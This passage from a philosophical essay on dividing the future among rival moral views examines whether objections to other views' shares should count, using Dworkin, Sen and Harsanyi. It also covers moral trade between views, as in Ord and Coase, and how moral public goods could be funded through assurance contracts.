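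Egalitarians have a better answer. Tarsney and colleagues describe a *relational* view, on which inequality is bad only between people who stand in some significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. This view isn't separable either, but it doesn't count inequality between us and the ancient Egyptians. Someone who held it could be indifferent to the wealth of another share if their own had no dealings with it, so a division would suit them better if it left fewer links between shares. Trade would make the inequality matter again, and so might the settlement itself, if it made all the shares members of one political community.

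The simplest way to escape the objection is to make value separable between all individuals. Given a few further assumptions, this leads to additive views such as total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Tarsney and colleagues don't think that everyone troubled by the objection has to accept full separability.

### Importance as a proportion

People may also feel that what they do matters less because so much else is going on. Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, defend a version of this feeling that doesn't make present choices depend on ancient Egypt. By the importance of a thing they mean the most that anyone can fittingly care about it, and they set it equal to

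(how much of what matters the thing contains) / (how much of what matters the whole universe contains)

If joy and suffering are what matter, a long marriage is more important than a brief affair because it contains more of both. The argument for the formula is that people have a limited capacity to care and should care about things in proportion to how much of what matters each contains. The more of it there is in the universe, the less of this capacity is left for any one thing.

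If welfare is all that matters, the averagists' 25 people make up 100% of the importance in a universe of their own, 62.5% when 75 others live at welfare 2, and under 5% when 2,500 others do. But the order of importance never changes. The 500 people at welfare 3 outweigh the 25 people at welfare 10 however many others there are, whereas for averagists the order flips at 292 others. If the Egyptians had lived glorious lives, everything that happens today would be a little less important, but the order of importance would be the same. The formula describes how much to care, not which futures to bring about, so someone could accept it and still use their share exactly as a total utilitarian would.

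Many people seem to think in proportions. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Bartels, almost half the subjects chose to save 225 lives out of 230 at risk instead of 230 out of 920. Lovett and Riedener think these people were mistaken to compare the lives saved with the size of one emergency instead of with the whole world. Other philosophers reject proportional thinking altogether, and MacAskill has written that the underlying intuition makes no sense. Lovett and Riedener accept the formula's strange consequence that a headache, if it were all that ever happened, would be more important than a murder in a world full of other joys and sorrows.

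## Should objections to what others do in their own shares count?

Averagists would prefer their neighbours to create fewer below-average lives, the traditionalist would prefer the hedonist not to copy minds, and the suffering-minimiser would prefer the nature-lover's galaxies to be empty. A settlement that lets each view run its own share overrides all three preferences. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about when a society may ignore such preferences, usually with laws about sex or race in mind. They call a preference about what others have or do an *external preference*. An outside concern is an external preference held by a moral view.

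### Why leave objections out?

Most of the argument starts from a form of utilitarianism on which governments should satisfy as many preferences as possible, weighted by strength. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing it exists upsets them. If the majority is large enough, this form of utilitarianism could favour removing the minority. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses this case alongside one from the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's case, a poor person gains at a richer person's expense, either because the government redistributes some money or because it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If the gains and losses are the same size under both policies, a theory based only on how satisfied people are must treat the policies as equally good.

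The utilitarian R.M. Hare replied that nobody in real life hates intensely enough to change the result of the sum. Chang answers that a larger majority can always make up for weaker feelings.

In the hundred-galaxies example, the four totals are in different units, but a utilitarian planner would have to assume that a point means the same on every view. On that assumption, a galaxy of traditional life is worth 1, a galaxy of blissful copied minds is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 because the traditionalist dislikes it, and a galaxy of wild nature is worth 1 − 1 = 0. To get the highest total, the planner would give all 100 galaxies to the traditionalist. If three views shared the traditionalist's dislike, a galaxy of copied minds would be worth −0.2, and the planner would leave it empty rather than give it to the hedonist, even though every mind in it would be blissful.

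If such dislikes are given less weight, the same problem returns once enough views share them. At a tenth of their strength, 26 views with the same dislike would still push the value of the hedonist's galaxy below zero. Chang therefore thinks a planner has to exclude external preferences entirely. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls such a rule an *input filter*, because it removes certain preferences before anyone adds them up. With a filter on all external preferences, a galaxy is worth 1 whether the hedonist, the nature-lover or the traditionalist has it, so the planner has no reason to favour any of the three.

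The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), defends this filter by appealing to equality. He thinks utilitarianism is appealing because it gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Suppose a community follows that rule, but many of its members adore a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the community counts their wish, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, almost as if the rule itself had favoured her. Likewise, people whose neighbours despise them get less, however modest their own demands. Dworkin therefore proposes a *right to moral independence*, under which nobody should have fewer goods or liberties just because others think their way of living is ignoble or wrong.

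The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter for a different reason. He thought our moral duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite. In a passage that Chang quotes, he writes that the hostile part of someone's personality "has no claim for a hearing" when we define what is good for society. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but not those based on affection for family and friends. He later accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion.

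### Counted twice, or not at all?

In an earlier version of the argument, Dworkin called the influence of Sarah's admirers a form of double counting, because her preferences counted once on her own account and again through theirs. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that nobody's preferences count twice, and that ignoring what the admirers want undercounts them, which the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker called "half counting". Chang agrees that calling the admirers' influence "double counting" is circular, since the phrase fits only if we have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count.

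Dworkin replied that he had meant the phrase as a summary of the argument and that Hart's complaint would have some force if people were casting votes. Someone who gives their only vote to Sarah has no vote left, and officials who threw it away would cheat the voter. But people can report as many preferences to a utilitarian planner as they like, and a wish for Sarah's success takes nothing away from the admirer's other wishes.

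A share of the future is more like a vote, because each of the four views gets 25 galaxies however many things it wants. The suffering-minimiser would use all its influence on what happens in other views' shares, so a settlement that ignores those wishes leaves it with none that count. Hart's complaint is therefore stronger for a division than for the utilitarian planner Dworkin had in mind.

Dworkin's other argument is about consistency. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences matter equally, which implies that the Nazi's theory is false and that officials should oppose it. According to Dworkin, officials can't also work to satisfy the Nazi's wish as they would a taste for poetry. Chang points out that this argument would exclude every political belief that conflicts with utilitarianism,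 including appealing ones such as John Rawls's theory of justice. He also doesn't think there is a strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can believe that a theory is false and still think its adherents' disappointment matters. But such a utilitarian, like a pollster, asks what people believe instead of what is true.

This argument doesn't apply well to dividing the future. People divide the future because they can't agree on which moral view is true, so they have to ask what each side believes. Dworkin makes an exception for a "thin" theory that says only how people with rival political theories should choose a constitution. Such a theory could give the Nazi's preference the same weight as the utilitarian's without contradicting itself. An agreement to divide the future looks much more like this thin theory than like utilitarianism.

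The argument from equality applies better here. Giving the hedonist fewer galaxies because the traditionalist finds copied minds distasteful would penalize the hedonist for living in a way the traditionalist looks down on. Dworkin argues that a minority restricted for the sake of safety can at least see that the majority had to protect its own interests, whereas restricting it because others find its way of life disgusting treats it as inferior.

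### Two readers and one book

Leaving out external preferences can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that some matters are nobody else's business. For example, society should let you sleep on your back or on your belly, even if most people are "nosey enough" to want you on your back. He shows that even a very weak version of this idea conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better.

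In an article on Econlib, an economics website, Mr Prude and Mr Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, and his second choice is to read it himself. In scores that fit these rankings, Prude loses 1 if he reads the book and 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if Prude does.

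| Who reads the book | Prude's score | Lewd's score | Total | Total without external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Lewd | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The conflict follows in three steps:

- "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does. If that is his own business, his preference decides, so "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads".
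- "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. By the same rule, "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads".
- Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so none is best. A filter that removes external preferences avoids the cycle by selecting "Lewd reads", which has the highest total in the last column. But both men would rather Prude read the book. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued more generally that any standard that depends on anything besides how satisfied people are will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off.

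The philosopher Allan Gibbard's remedy is to let people give up their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes it as a system of *alienable* rights, in which each person has the final say over certain choices but can waive it. Prude and Lewd could then voluntarily sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, and get the outcome they both prefer. Chang adds that a liberal has no good reason to stop them, since the right to make contracts is one of the rights liberals value most.

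Sen replied that the contract would be hard to enforce, because Lewd can't make sure that Prude really reads the book. Chang thinks this shows only that a good outcome may be out of reach. Sen also objected that Gibbard's system always sacrifices rights over personal matters to meddling preferences. But under the contract, each man's meddling preference overrides only his own personal one, and only because he cares more about it. Finally, Sen pointed out that one of the men might refuse to sign because he believes in minding his own business. Chang says that such a man doesn't really prefer the outcome the contract would bring about, all things considered, so the conflict disappears.

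Robert Nozick answered that rights fix some features of the world before society chooses anything. Lewd and Prude each decide for themselves whether to read, and society ranks only the options that remain. Suzumura describes work that grew out of this idea and uses game theory to define rights. A division of the future is close to Nozick's model, since each view decides what happens in its own share. But if the views can't change their shares by agreement, they may be stuck with an outcome they would all like to change.

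Chang combines the filter with Gibbard's remedy. External preferences get no weight when people's interests conflict, but if everyone prefers some change, it goes ahead whatever their motives. Under this rule, the traditionalist couldn't demand that the hedonist stop copying minds, but could offer the hedonist something in return for stopping.

This works well for Prude and Lewd because the contract affects nobody else. But the animals in the nature-lover's galaxies can't sign a contract and have nothing to offer in return for a life without hunger or parasites. They benefit from a contract only if the holders of some view care enough to trade for one on their behalf.

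### What a full filter leaves out

Filtering out all external preferences cancels both objections in the hundred-galaxies case. The traditionalist's score rises from 15 to 25 and the suffering-minimiser's from −25 to 0. The suffering-minimiser can't score above 0, so the division now looks perfect for it.

Filtering out objections to other people's shares improves nothing in the eyes of those who object to wild nature. There are still 25 galaxies of it, and they would still give up everything they own to be rid of one. The filter changes the planner's sum but not how they rank futures, so they have as much reason as before to reject the settlement. Chang accounts for this by defining the Pareto principle in terms of what people actually prefer, including their external preferences.

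The filter would also remove goodwill. Dworkin's external preferences include kind ones, because a person can lose out when others feel more sympathy for somebody else. If officials already count a poor family's welfare, the argument goes, then also counting their neighbours' pleasure at seeing them do well gives extra weight to families with affectionate neighbours. But this assumes that the family's own welfare counts. If a settlement gives digital beings no share and also ignores the minority that cares about them, nothing that happens to those beings affects the sum.

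The same is true of the animals in the nature-lover's galaxies. The suffering-minimiser is the only one of the four views that counts what they go through, so removing its −25 also removes their suffering from the total. Its adherents think the animals' pain would be bad even if they never learned of it, so their objection isn't just a personal taste.

Hart asked whether the heterosexual liberals who helped repeal England's laws against homosexual relationships in 1967 also had external preferences. Dworkin replied that their preferences didn't justify repeal. They argued that the laws were unjust, and that argument would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted reform. On this view, citizens may vote for foreign aid or conservation because they think it right, as long as they don't treat the popularity of their opinion as part of the argument.

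If we apply this to the hundred galaxies, the number of views that object to wild nature shouldn't matter, because the animals would suffer just as much whether ten suffering-minimising views objected or none did. So even if something is wrong with those galaxies, −25 is a poor measure of it. A better measure would count the animals directly.

The four views would disagree about how to do that. The nature-lover may think most wild animals have lives worth living. An impartial count would include the animals' pleasures, which the absolute suffering-focused view ignores, and could favour the nature-lover. The traditionalist might also say that copying minds is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but can't point to anyone in the hedonist's galaxies who is worse off.

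Chang explains that Dworkin originally wanted to filter out even some preferences about a person's own life, if they depend on moral beliefs about others. An example is an ascetic's preference to consume little so that other people can have more. A planner who followed this rule would see environmentalists' recycling as a distortion and have a reason to discourage it. The rule would also make the suffering-minimiser's empty galaxies look like waste. Chang rejects this extension because he thinks people should be free to let their morals shape their own lives. On his version, a traditionalist's wish to have no copied minds in its own share is a personal preference and counts in full.

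### Narrower filters

Several less drastic filters keep some objections and discard others. Harsanyi first proposed filtering by motive. This would discard envy and malice but keep the suffering-minimiser's objection, which comes from compassion. It would also keep the traditionalist's, unless that comes from contempt for the copied minds. Baker suggested excluding only preferences that deny people's equal worth. According to Chang, the legal scholar Larry Alexander noted that many moral beliefs pass that test, such as the belief that men and women should have different roles, which needn't imply that either sex is worth less. A traditionalist's objection would also pass if they think that copying minds is degrading but that the copies matter as much as anyone.

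The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses malice in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes machines whose purpose is to satisfy human preferences. Some people want others to suffer, and a machine that served every preference would help them. Russell follows Harsanyi in suggesting that machines could give such preferences no weight. Envy and pride are harder to deal with. Let w_A be Alice's own wellbeing and w_B be Bob's, and suppose that her overall satisfaction is

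w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

where C is how much she cares about Bob, E her envy and P her pride. Collecting the terms gives (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B. If E + P is greater than C, Alice gains when Bob does worse, just as a sadist would, even if she wishes him well. The person who wants more galactic art installations than a rival is in this position. Discarding every preference that rewards somebody else's loss would therefore remove a lot of ordinary ambition along with the cruelty.

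Motives are also hard to separate. People who object to pornographic posters may dislike the sight of them, worry about their children, condemn the customers, or all of these at once. Dworkin thinks that even the objectors couldn't separate these motives. He would allow a restriction that rests on mixed motives only if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, so pornography could be confined to certain shops but not banned. Applied to a division, this rule might require the hedonist to keep its advertising out of the traditionalist's share, but would still let it fill its own galaxies with copied minds.

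A different filter ignores motives and counts an objection only if the practice has a victim. It follows John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. As Dworkin notes, if harm includes the distress that people feel about what others do, almost anything could count as harmful, so the victim has to be someone other than the distressed objector. He also argues that if pornography caused violent crime, a government could restrict it without condemning anyone's character, because it would have the same reason to restrict the Bible if the Bible caused crime. The suffering-minimiser's objection is similar, since it would apply equally to the same amount of pain in a galaxy full of monasteries.

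This filter discards the traditionalist's −10, because the copied minds are blissful, and keeps the suffering-minimiser's −25. It would also have discarded nineteenth-century objections to polygamy, at least where everyone involved was content. Neither side of the Temple Mount dispute is likely to accept the filter, because it gives their grief no weight if nobody is hurt when one building replaces another.

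A victim filter also requires people with different moral views to agree on who can be a victim. They would have to decide whether a chicken's pain counts, whether a digital mind feels anything, and whether a person is wronged by being given a miserable life when the alternative was never existing. These are some of the questions on which moral views differ most. If the filter counts animals as victims, people who think animals don't matter will see it as imposing somebody else's morality.

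A still narrower filter keeps an objection only if the victim did not consent. Mill's principle implies this as well, since he held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. Suppose some adults in one share choose a painful initiation. The victim filter would keep an outsider's objection because people get hurt, but the consent filter would discard it. The suffering-minimiser's complaint about wild animals passes the consent filter because animals can't consent.

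| Filter | Suffering-minimiser's −25 | Traditionalist's −10 | Envy of a rival | Objection to a painful rite that adults choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No external preferences | discards | discards | discards | discards |
| No malice or envy | keeps | keeps, unless it comes from contempt | discards | keeps |
| No denial of equal worth | keeps | keeps, unless it treats copies as inferior | keeps | keeps |
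| Only if there is a victim | keeps | discards | discards | keeps |
| Only if the victim did not consent | keeps | discards | discards | discards |

Of the five, only the two in the last rows keep the suffering-minimiser's objection and always discard the traditionalist's. A settlement could use either to decide which objections deserve compensation, or which practices the views might ban in every share. Under either, the traditionalist could still condemn what the hedonist does.

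Consent is a weaker safeguard where people can design minds. A view could create workers who sincerely agree to painful lives, and the filter would then discard every outside objection. Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which may rest on mistakes or strong emotions, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the facts and reasoned carefully. That test would rule out the consent of a worker who agreed because of a lie, but not that of a worker designed to want the work, since no further facts or reasoning would change their mind. The suffering-minimiser would still object to that worker's pain, even if nobody within the share did.

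## Can trade between views remove what they object to?

Even if a settlement gives the suffering-minimiser's objection no weight, the suffering-minimiser may still be able to offer the nature-lover a trade. It holds 25 galaxies that it has no use for, and the nature-lover would like more galaxies. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) uses its title for any trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible.

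In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor, though neither changes their moral views. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

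Trade can work even between people who want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Each would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have the two donations cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree to some extent about the facts. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will value the original pair of donations at $500 for their own cause. They should still agree to the trade if each values a dollar for Oxfam at more than a quarter of a dollar for their cause.

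Ord compares every deal with a *default*, which is what the parties would do without a deal. If no single option beats the default for both sides, they can toss a coin between two options, or one side can compensate the other. In a division of the future, the default is that each view does as it likes with its share, and the obvious compensation is galaxies.

### Bargaining over cattle and crops

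Economists have a similar idea about ordinary harms. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that when smoke from a factory harms the neighbours, preventing that harm would harm the factory's owner, so the question is which harm is more serious. In his view, the traditional remedies of making the owner pay damages, taxing the smoke or keeping factories out of the area come from considering only the harm to the neighbours.

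In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3 tons and three destroy 6 tons, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher liable, he will keep a third steer only if it brings in more than $3 above its other costs. If the law doesn't make him liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and keeping the steer means turning down that money. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

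The argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that everyone knows who has which right. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to bring the future closer to these conditions, by finding deals that benefit both sides, negotiating them cheaply and making contracts that nobody can break.

### What the suffering-minimiser can buy

Suppose the nature-lover could also fill a galaxy with suffering-free nature, which has forests, reefs and animals but no pain. It values a galaxy of wild nature at 1 and a suffering-free one at *v*, somewhere between 0 and 1.

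Without a deal, the nature-lover scores 25. If it makes all its galaxies suffering-free in return for *g* extra ones, it will hold 25 + g galaxies worth v each. It is no worse off if

v(25 + g) ≥ 25, which means g ≥ 25(1 − v)/v

At v = 0.9, the smallest acceptable offer is 25 × 0.1/0.9 = 2.8 galaxies. In exchange, all the suffering ends and the suffering-minimiser's score rises from −25 to 0. The suffering-minimiser has only 25 galaxies to offer, so it can remove all the suffering only if 25(1 − v)/v is at most 25, which requires v to be at least 0.5.

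If v is lower, the suffering-minimiser can offer all 25 galaxies in return for a partial conversion. The nature-lover then holds 50 galaxies. If *w* of them stay wild and the other 50 − w are suffering-free, it breaks even when

w + v(50 − w) = 25, which means w = 25(1 − 2v)/(1 − v)

At v = 0.4, w = 25 × 0.2/0.6 ≈ 8.3, so the nature-lover converts 16.7 of its original galaxies and also keeps the 25 new ones free of suffering.

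| Value of suffering-free nature (v) | Galaxies the suffering-minimiser gives up | Original galaxies converted | Galaxies that stay wild | Suffering-minimiser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 16.7 | 8.3 | −8.3 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 6.3 | 18.8 | −18.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

At v = 0 there is no trade, because an extra galaxy is worthless to the nature-lover unless it has wild nature, in which case it adds as much suffering as the nature-lover would remove by emptying one of its own.

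The value of v is hard to guess. Someone who loves forests and birdsong might hardly miss the parasites. Someone who values evolution and the struggle between predator and prey might regard a painless copy as artificial, and their v would be close to 0.

The prices in the table don't depend on how strongly the suffering-minimiser objects. If it counted each wild galaxy as −1,000 instead of −1, it would still have only 25 galaxies to spend and would buy the same conversions. How much trade helps the animals depends instead on how much the objectors own. With *e* galaxies, they can buy full removal only if v is at least 25/(25 + e), so with 5 galaxies instead of 25, v would have to be at least 0.83.

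Partial conversion also has no value to some objectors. A view that loses 1 if there is any suffering anywhere, and nothing otherwise, still loses 1 under the deal at v = 0.4, because 8.3 wild galaxies remain.

The traditionalist's calculation is different because it has a use for its own galaxies. The hedonist's 25 galaxies of copied minds lower the traditionalist's score by 10 points. Suppose the hedonist values a galaxy of blissful minds that aren't copies at 0.9. The traditionalist would again have to give it 2.8 galaxies to convert all 25, and the traditionalist's score would rise from 15 to 22.2. If the hedonist valued such galaxies at 0.71, the traditionalist would have to give up about 10 galaxies, which would cancel its gain. Below that value, the traditionalist does better to put up with the copies.

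### How the price could go wrong

At v = 0.9, the nature-lover would accept as few as 2.8 galaxies, but the suffering-minimiser would give up all 25, since it has no other use for them. A tough negotiator could therefore raise the nature-lover's score from 25 to 45, for example by pretending that v is 0.5, so that 25 galaxies seems to be the fewest the nature-lover would accept.

Ord calls the underlying problem one of *counterfactual trust*. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. Similarly, if the nature-lover was going to remove the suffering from its galaxies anyway, the suffering-minimiser would gain nothing from the trade. A contract can't establish what would have happened without it. Each side also needs *factual trust* that the other is keeping its promise, but Ord thinks regular checks, or deposits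 that a cheat would lose, can help with that.

The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Coase acknowledged that the rancher might enlarge his herd before negotiations to get a bigger payment, though he thought this wouldn't affect the eventual size of the herd. Views that create suffering to extract payments are a separate and more serious problem.

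Little moral trade takes place today, and attempts to organise it have had mixed results. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped voters in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later found the practice lawful. In 2012, the site Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity instead. It asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before matching any donations.

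A trade can also make the outcome worse according to views that had no part in it. Conversion at v = 0.9 creates 27.8 galaxies of suffering-free nature, which might appal people who regard engineered animals as a mockery of real ones. Ord expects most trades to please more bystanders than they upset, provided people of all views take part.

### Who starts with the right

All these trades assume that the nature-lover has the right to keep its galaxies wild. Suppose instead that the suffering-minimiser has the right to forbid suffering in every share. The nature-lover would then need permission for wild nature, but it would have nothing to offer in return, because the suffering-minimiser would already have its best possible score of 0 and extra galaxies couldn't raise it.

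| v | Wild galaxies if the nature-lover has the right | Wild galaxies if the suffering-minimiser has the right | Nature-lover's score in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 25 or 22.5 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 | 0 | 25 or 10 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 or 0 |

At v = 0.9, Coase's result holds. The suffering ends whoever has the right, and the right determines only who has to give something up. At lower values of v, the right also determines how much suffering there is. The rancher and the farmer both want dollars, so the farmer can always accept money as compensation or offer it as payment. The suffering-minimiser doesn't want more galaxies, so it would never trade away a ban on the suffering, and if it starts without the ban, it has too few galaxies to trade for one.

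For the same reason, it wouldn't help to let the nature-lover keep its galaxies wild if it pays damages. A farmer who receives $3 for $3 of lost crops is as well off as before, but to the suffering-minimiser, no payment in galaxies makes up for a wild galaxy. A settlement's starting rules can therefore matter a great deal to the suffering-minimiser, even if bargaining afterwards is free and perfectly honest.

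### Hybrid goods

Suffering-free nature is a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more views. In an example from Forethought, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

If *n* linear views hold equal shares and each cares only about its own favourite use, each gets 1/n of its maximum. If they all switch to a hybrid good that gives each view a fraction *h* of its maximum, their scores are multiplied by n × h, so they gain only if h is greater than 1/n. Two views can therefore at best double their scores. A hundred views could in principle multiply theirs by almost a hundred, but only with a good that is close to ideal for all of them. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor doubt that such a good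 would exist in most cases.

Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise expect small gains from trade if the main views are linear and value all times equally, because such views are so exacting about how to use each galaxy. This is a strong reason to doubt that h is high when each view cares only about producing its favourite good.

Outside concerns make even mediocre compromises worthwhile. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, has a suitable example. He is interested in how one person should act when torn between moral theories, and he imagines the theories as owners who each control part of that person's resources and can make contracts. The arithmetic is the same for two views with equal shares. There are 100 units to spend on three goods, X, Y and Z, in amounts x, y and z, and the views' scores are

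- first view: 10x + 9y − 10z
- second view: −10x + 9y + 10z

Without a contract, one owner spends 50 units on X and the other spends 50 on Z. Each gains 500 from its own purchase, loses 500 from the other's, and ends up with 0. If they agree to spend everything on Y, each ends up with 900.

If the two views didn't object to each other's favourites, each would score 500 without a contract, and Y would be an improvement only if it were worth more than 5 a unit. Because they do object, each scores 0 by default, and Y would be an improvement at any value above 0. Strong mutual objections therefore leave more to gain from trade, but only because they make the default so bad.

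The suffering-minimiser is also unusually easy to satisfy with a hybrid good. It only needs a galaxy to be free of suffering, so the hedonist's galaxies of bliss are already as good as possible by its standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry applies mainly to views like the nature-lover's, which value the thing that causes the suffering.

### When many people share an objection

So far, one view has cared enough to give up resources for what it wants. An objection might also be widespread but mild. Suppose 100 views own one galaxy each, value it at 1, and lose 0.05 for every galaxy of wild nature elsewhere. A nature-lover with v = 0.5 will convert one of its galaxies from wild nature in return for one more galaxy. No single view would give up its galaxy, worth 1, for a gain of 0.05. But if all 100 views contributed a hundredth of their galaxies, each would lose 0.01 and gain 0.05.

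The end of that suffering is then a moral public good. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor use a simple model to show how much can depend on whether people pay for such goods together. In the model, people spend money on three things:

- *basics* (x), such as food and shelter, which matter a lot at first but less and less as people get more of them
- *self-sims* (y), simulations of themselves, which nobody else values
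- *consensium* (g), a good that everybody values a little whoever pays for it, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people

Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Everything costs $1 a unit, and the world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls all the money | $400 | the rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal wealth, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
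| 10 billion people with equal wealth, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to a person's utility, where x is what they have already spent on basics. At $400 this falls to 0.025, which is what a dollar of self-sims adds, so people spend the rest on self-sims. A dollar of consensium adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so nobody buys any alone. But if 10 billion people agree that each will give a dollar whenever the others do, each person's dollar leads to 10 billion dollars' worth of consensium. That adds 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. People then stop buying basics at $100 and spend everything else on consensium. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505, even though everyone values a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium.

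This agreement would not be worth making with fewer than 5 billion people. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are also quite plausible, and far fewer people would then be enough. It concludes that power should be spread widely, as long as the people who hold it can act together.

The same mechanism would fund anything that enough people mildly want. Forethought suggests that people might band together to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space as nature preserves. It treats the preserves as worthless, but to the suffering-minimiser they would be a disaster. If ten billion people were slightly fond of wild nature, together they could create far more of it than the nature-lover would alone.

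### Why people may not pay

Everyone in the model is better off if all 10 billion people contribute, but each person would do even better by keeping their own money for self-sims while the others contribute. Governments usually solve this *free-rider problem* for roads and armies by collecting taxes.

One voluntary approach is an *assurance contract*, in which people sign a promise to pay that takes effect only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If only 90% must sign, each person has a reason to sign only if their signature is likely to determine whether the contract takes effect.

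Forethought works this out for *N* people who value a dollar of the common good at *m* times a dollar of their own. The contract takes effect if a fraction *q* of them sign, and each signatory then pays $1. If the contract succeeds, a signatory gains mqN − 1 and a non-signatory gains mqN. In the case where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability has to make people indifferent between signing and not signing:

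P(exactly qN − 1 others sign) × (mqN − 1) = P(at least qN others sign)

The left side is what a person gains by signing when their signature is decisive, and the right side is the dollar they waste when the contract would have succeeded without them. With 1,000 people, m = 1% and q = 90%, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people and m = 0.1%, it succeeds 99% of the time. But if m is 0.001% for the same population, the chance of success is 0.001%, although each signatory would get $900 worth of benefit for $1 if the contract succeeded.

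These figures assume that nobody can arrange in advance who will sign. If 900 particular people out of the 1,000 were expected to sign and the other 100 were not, each of the 900 would know that the contract depended on them and would have a reason to sign. That is hard to organise among millions of strangers, but it might be feasible for a few views with recognised representatives. If six views shared an objection and a contract needed all six signatures, none of them could free-ride on the others once the contract had been proposed.

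People could still try to avoid being asked to join the contract by appearing not to care about suffering, since they would then benefit from the result without contributing. Forethought worries that advanced technology would let people change their own minds so that they sincerely no longer want the public good. The organisers could commit to including everyone who ever cared, but people would then have a reason to change their minds before the organisers did so.

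Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. *Dominant assurance contracts* pay signatories a small sum if the contract fails, but that gives people no reason to sign if they expect it to succeed without them. *Quadratic funding* tops up people's donations, but somebody has to provide the extra money. Forethought also cites a proof by the economists Saijo and Yamato (2010) that certain kinds of one-round voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid.

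Forethought therefore thinks, for now, that taxation is the best way to fund moral public goods, though it admits that taxation makes people pay for things they don't care about. It recommends keeping one government, or a small number of them, with the power to tax. This is awkward for dividing the future, which is attractive because each view controls its own share. Forethought warns against arrangements such as a world of millions of independent shares with no power to compel contributions. But a tax on every share to buy out the nature-lover would also take galaxies from the hedonist, who doesn't mind wild nature.

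### When cooperation makes no difference

The case for spreading power and acting together depends on people's preferences. In several alternatives to the model that Forethought checked, acting together never reduced spending on common goods but sometimes had no effect, and spreading wealth more widely sometimes reduced that spending.

In one such case, each person wants one unit of a personal good and no more. Suppose there are *B* units of resources in total. A dictator with these preferences takes one unit and spends the other *B* − 1 on the common good. If there are *N* people instead, they take one unit each and spend only the remaining *B* − *N* on the common good, unless *N* is large enough for cooperation to make the common good a better use of resources from the start.

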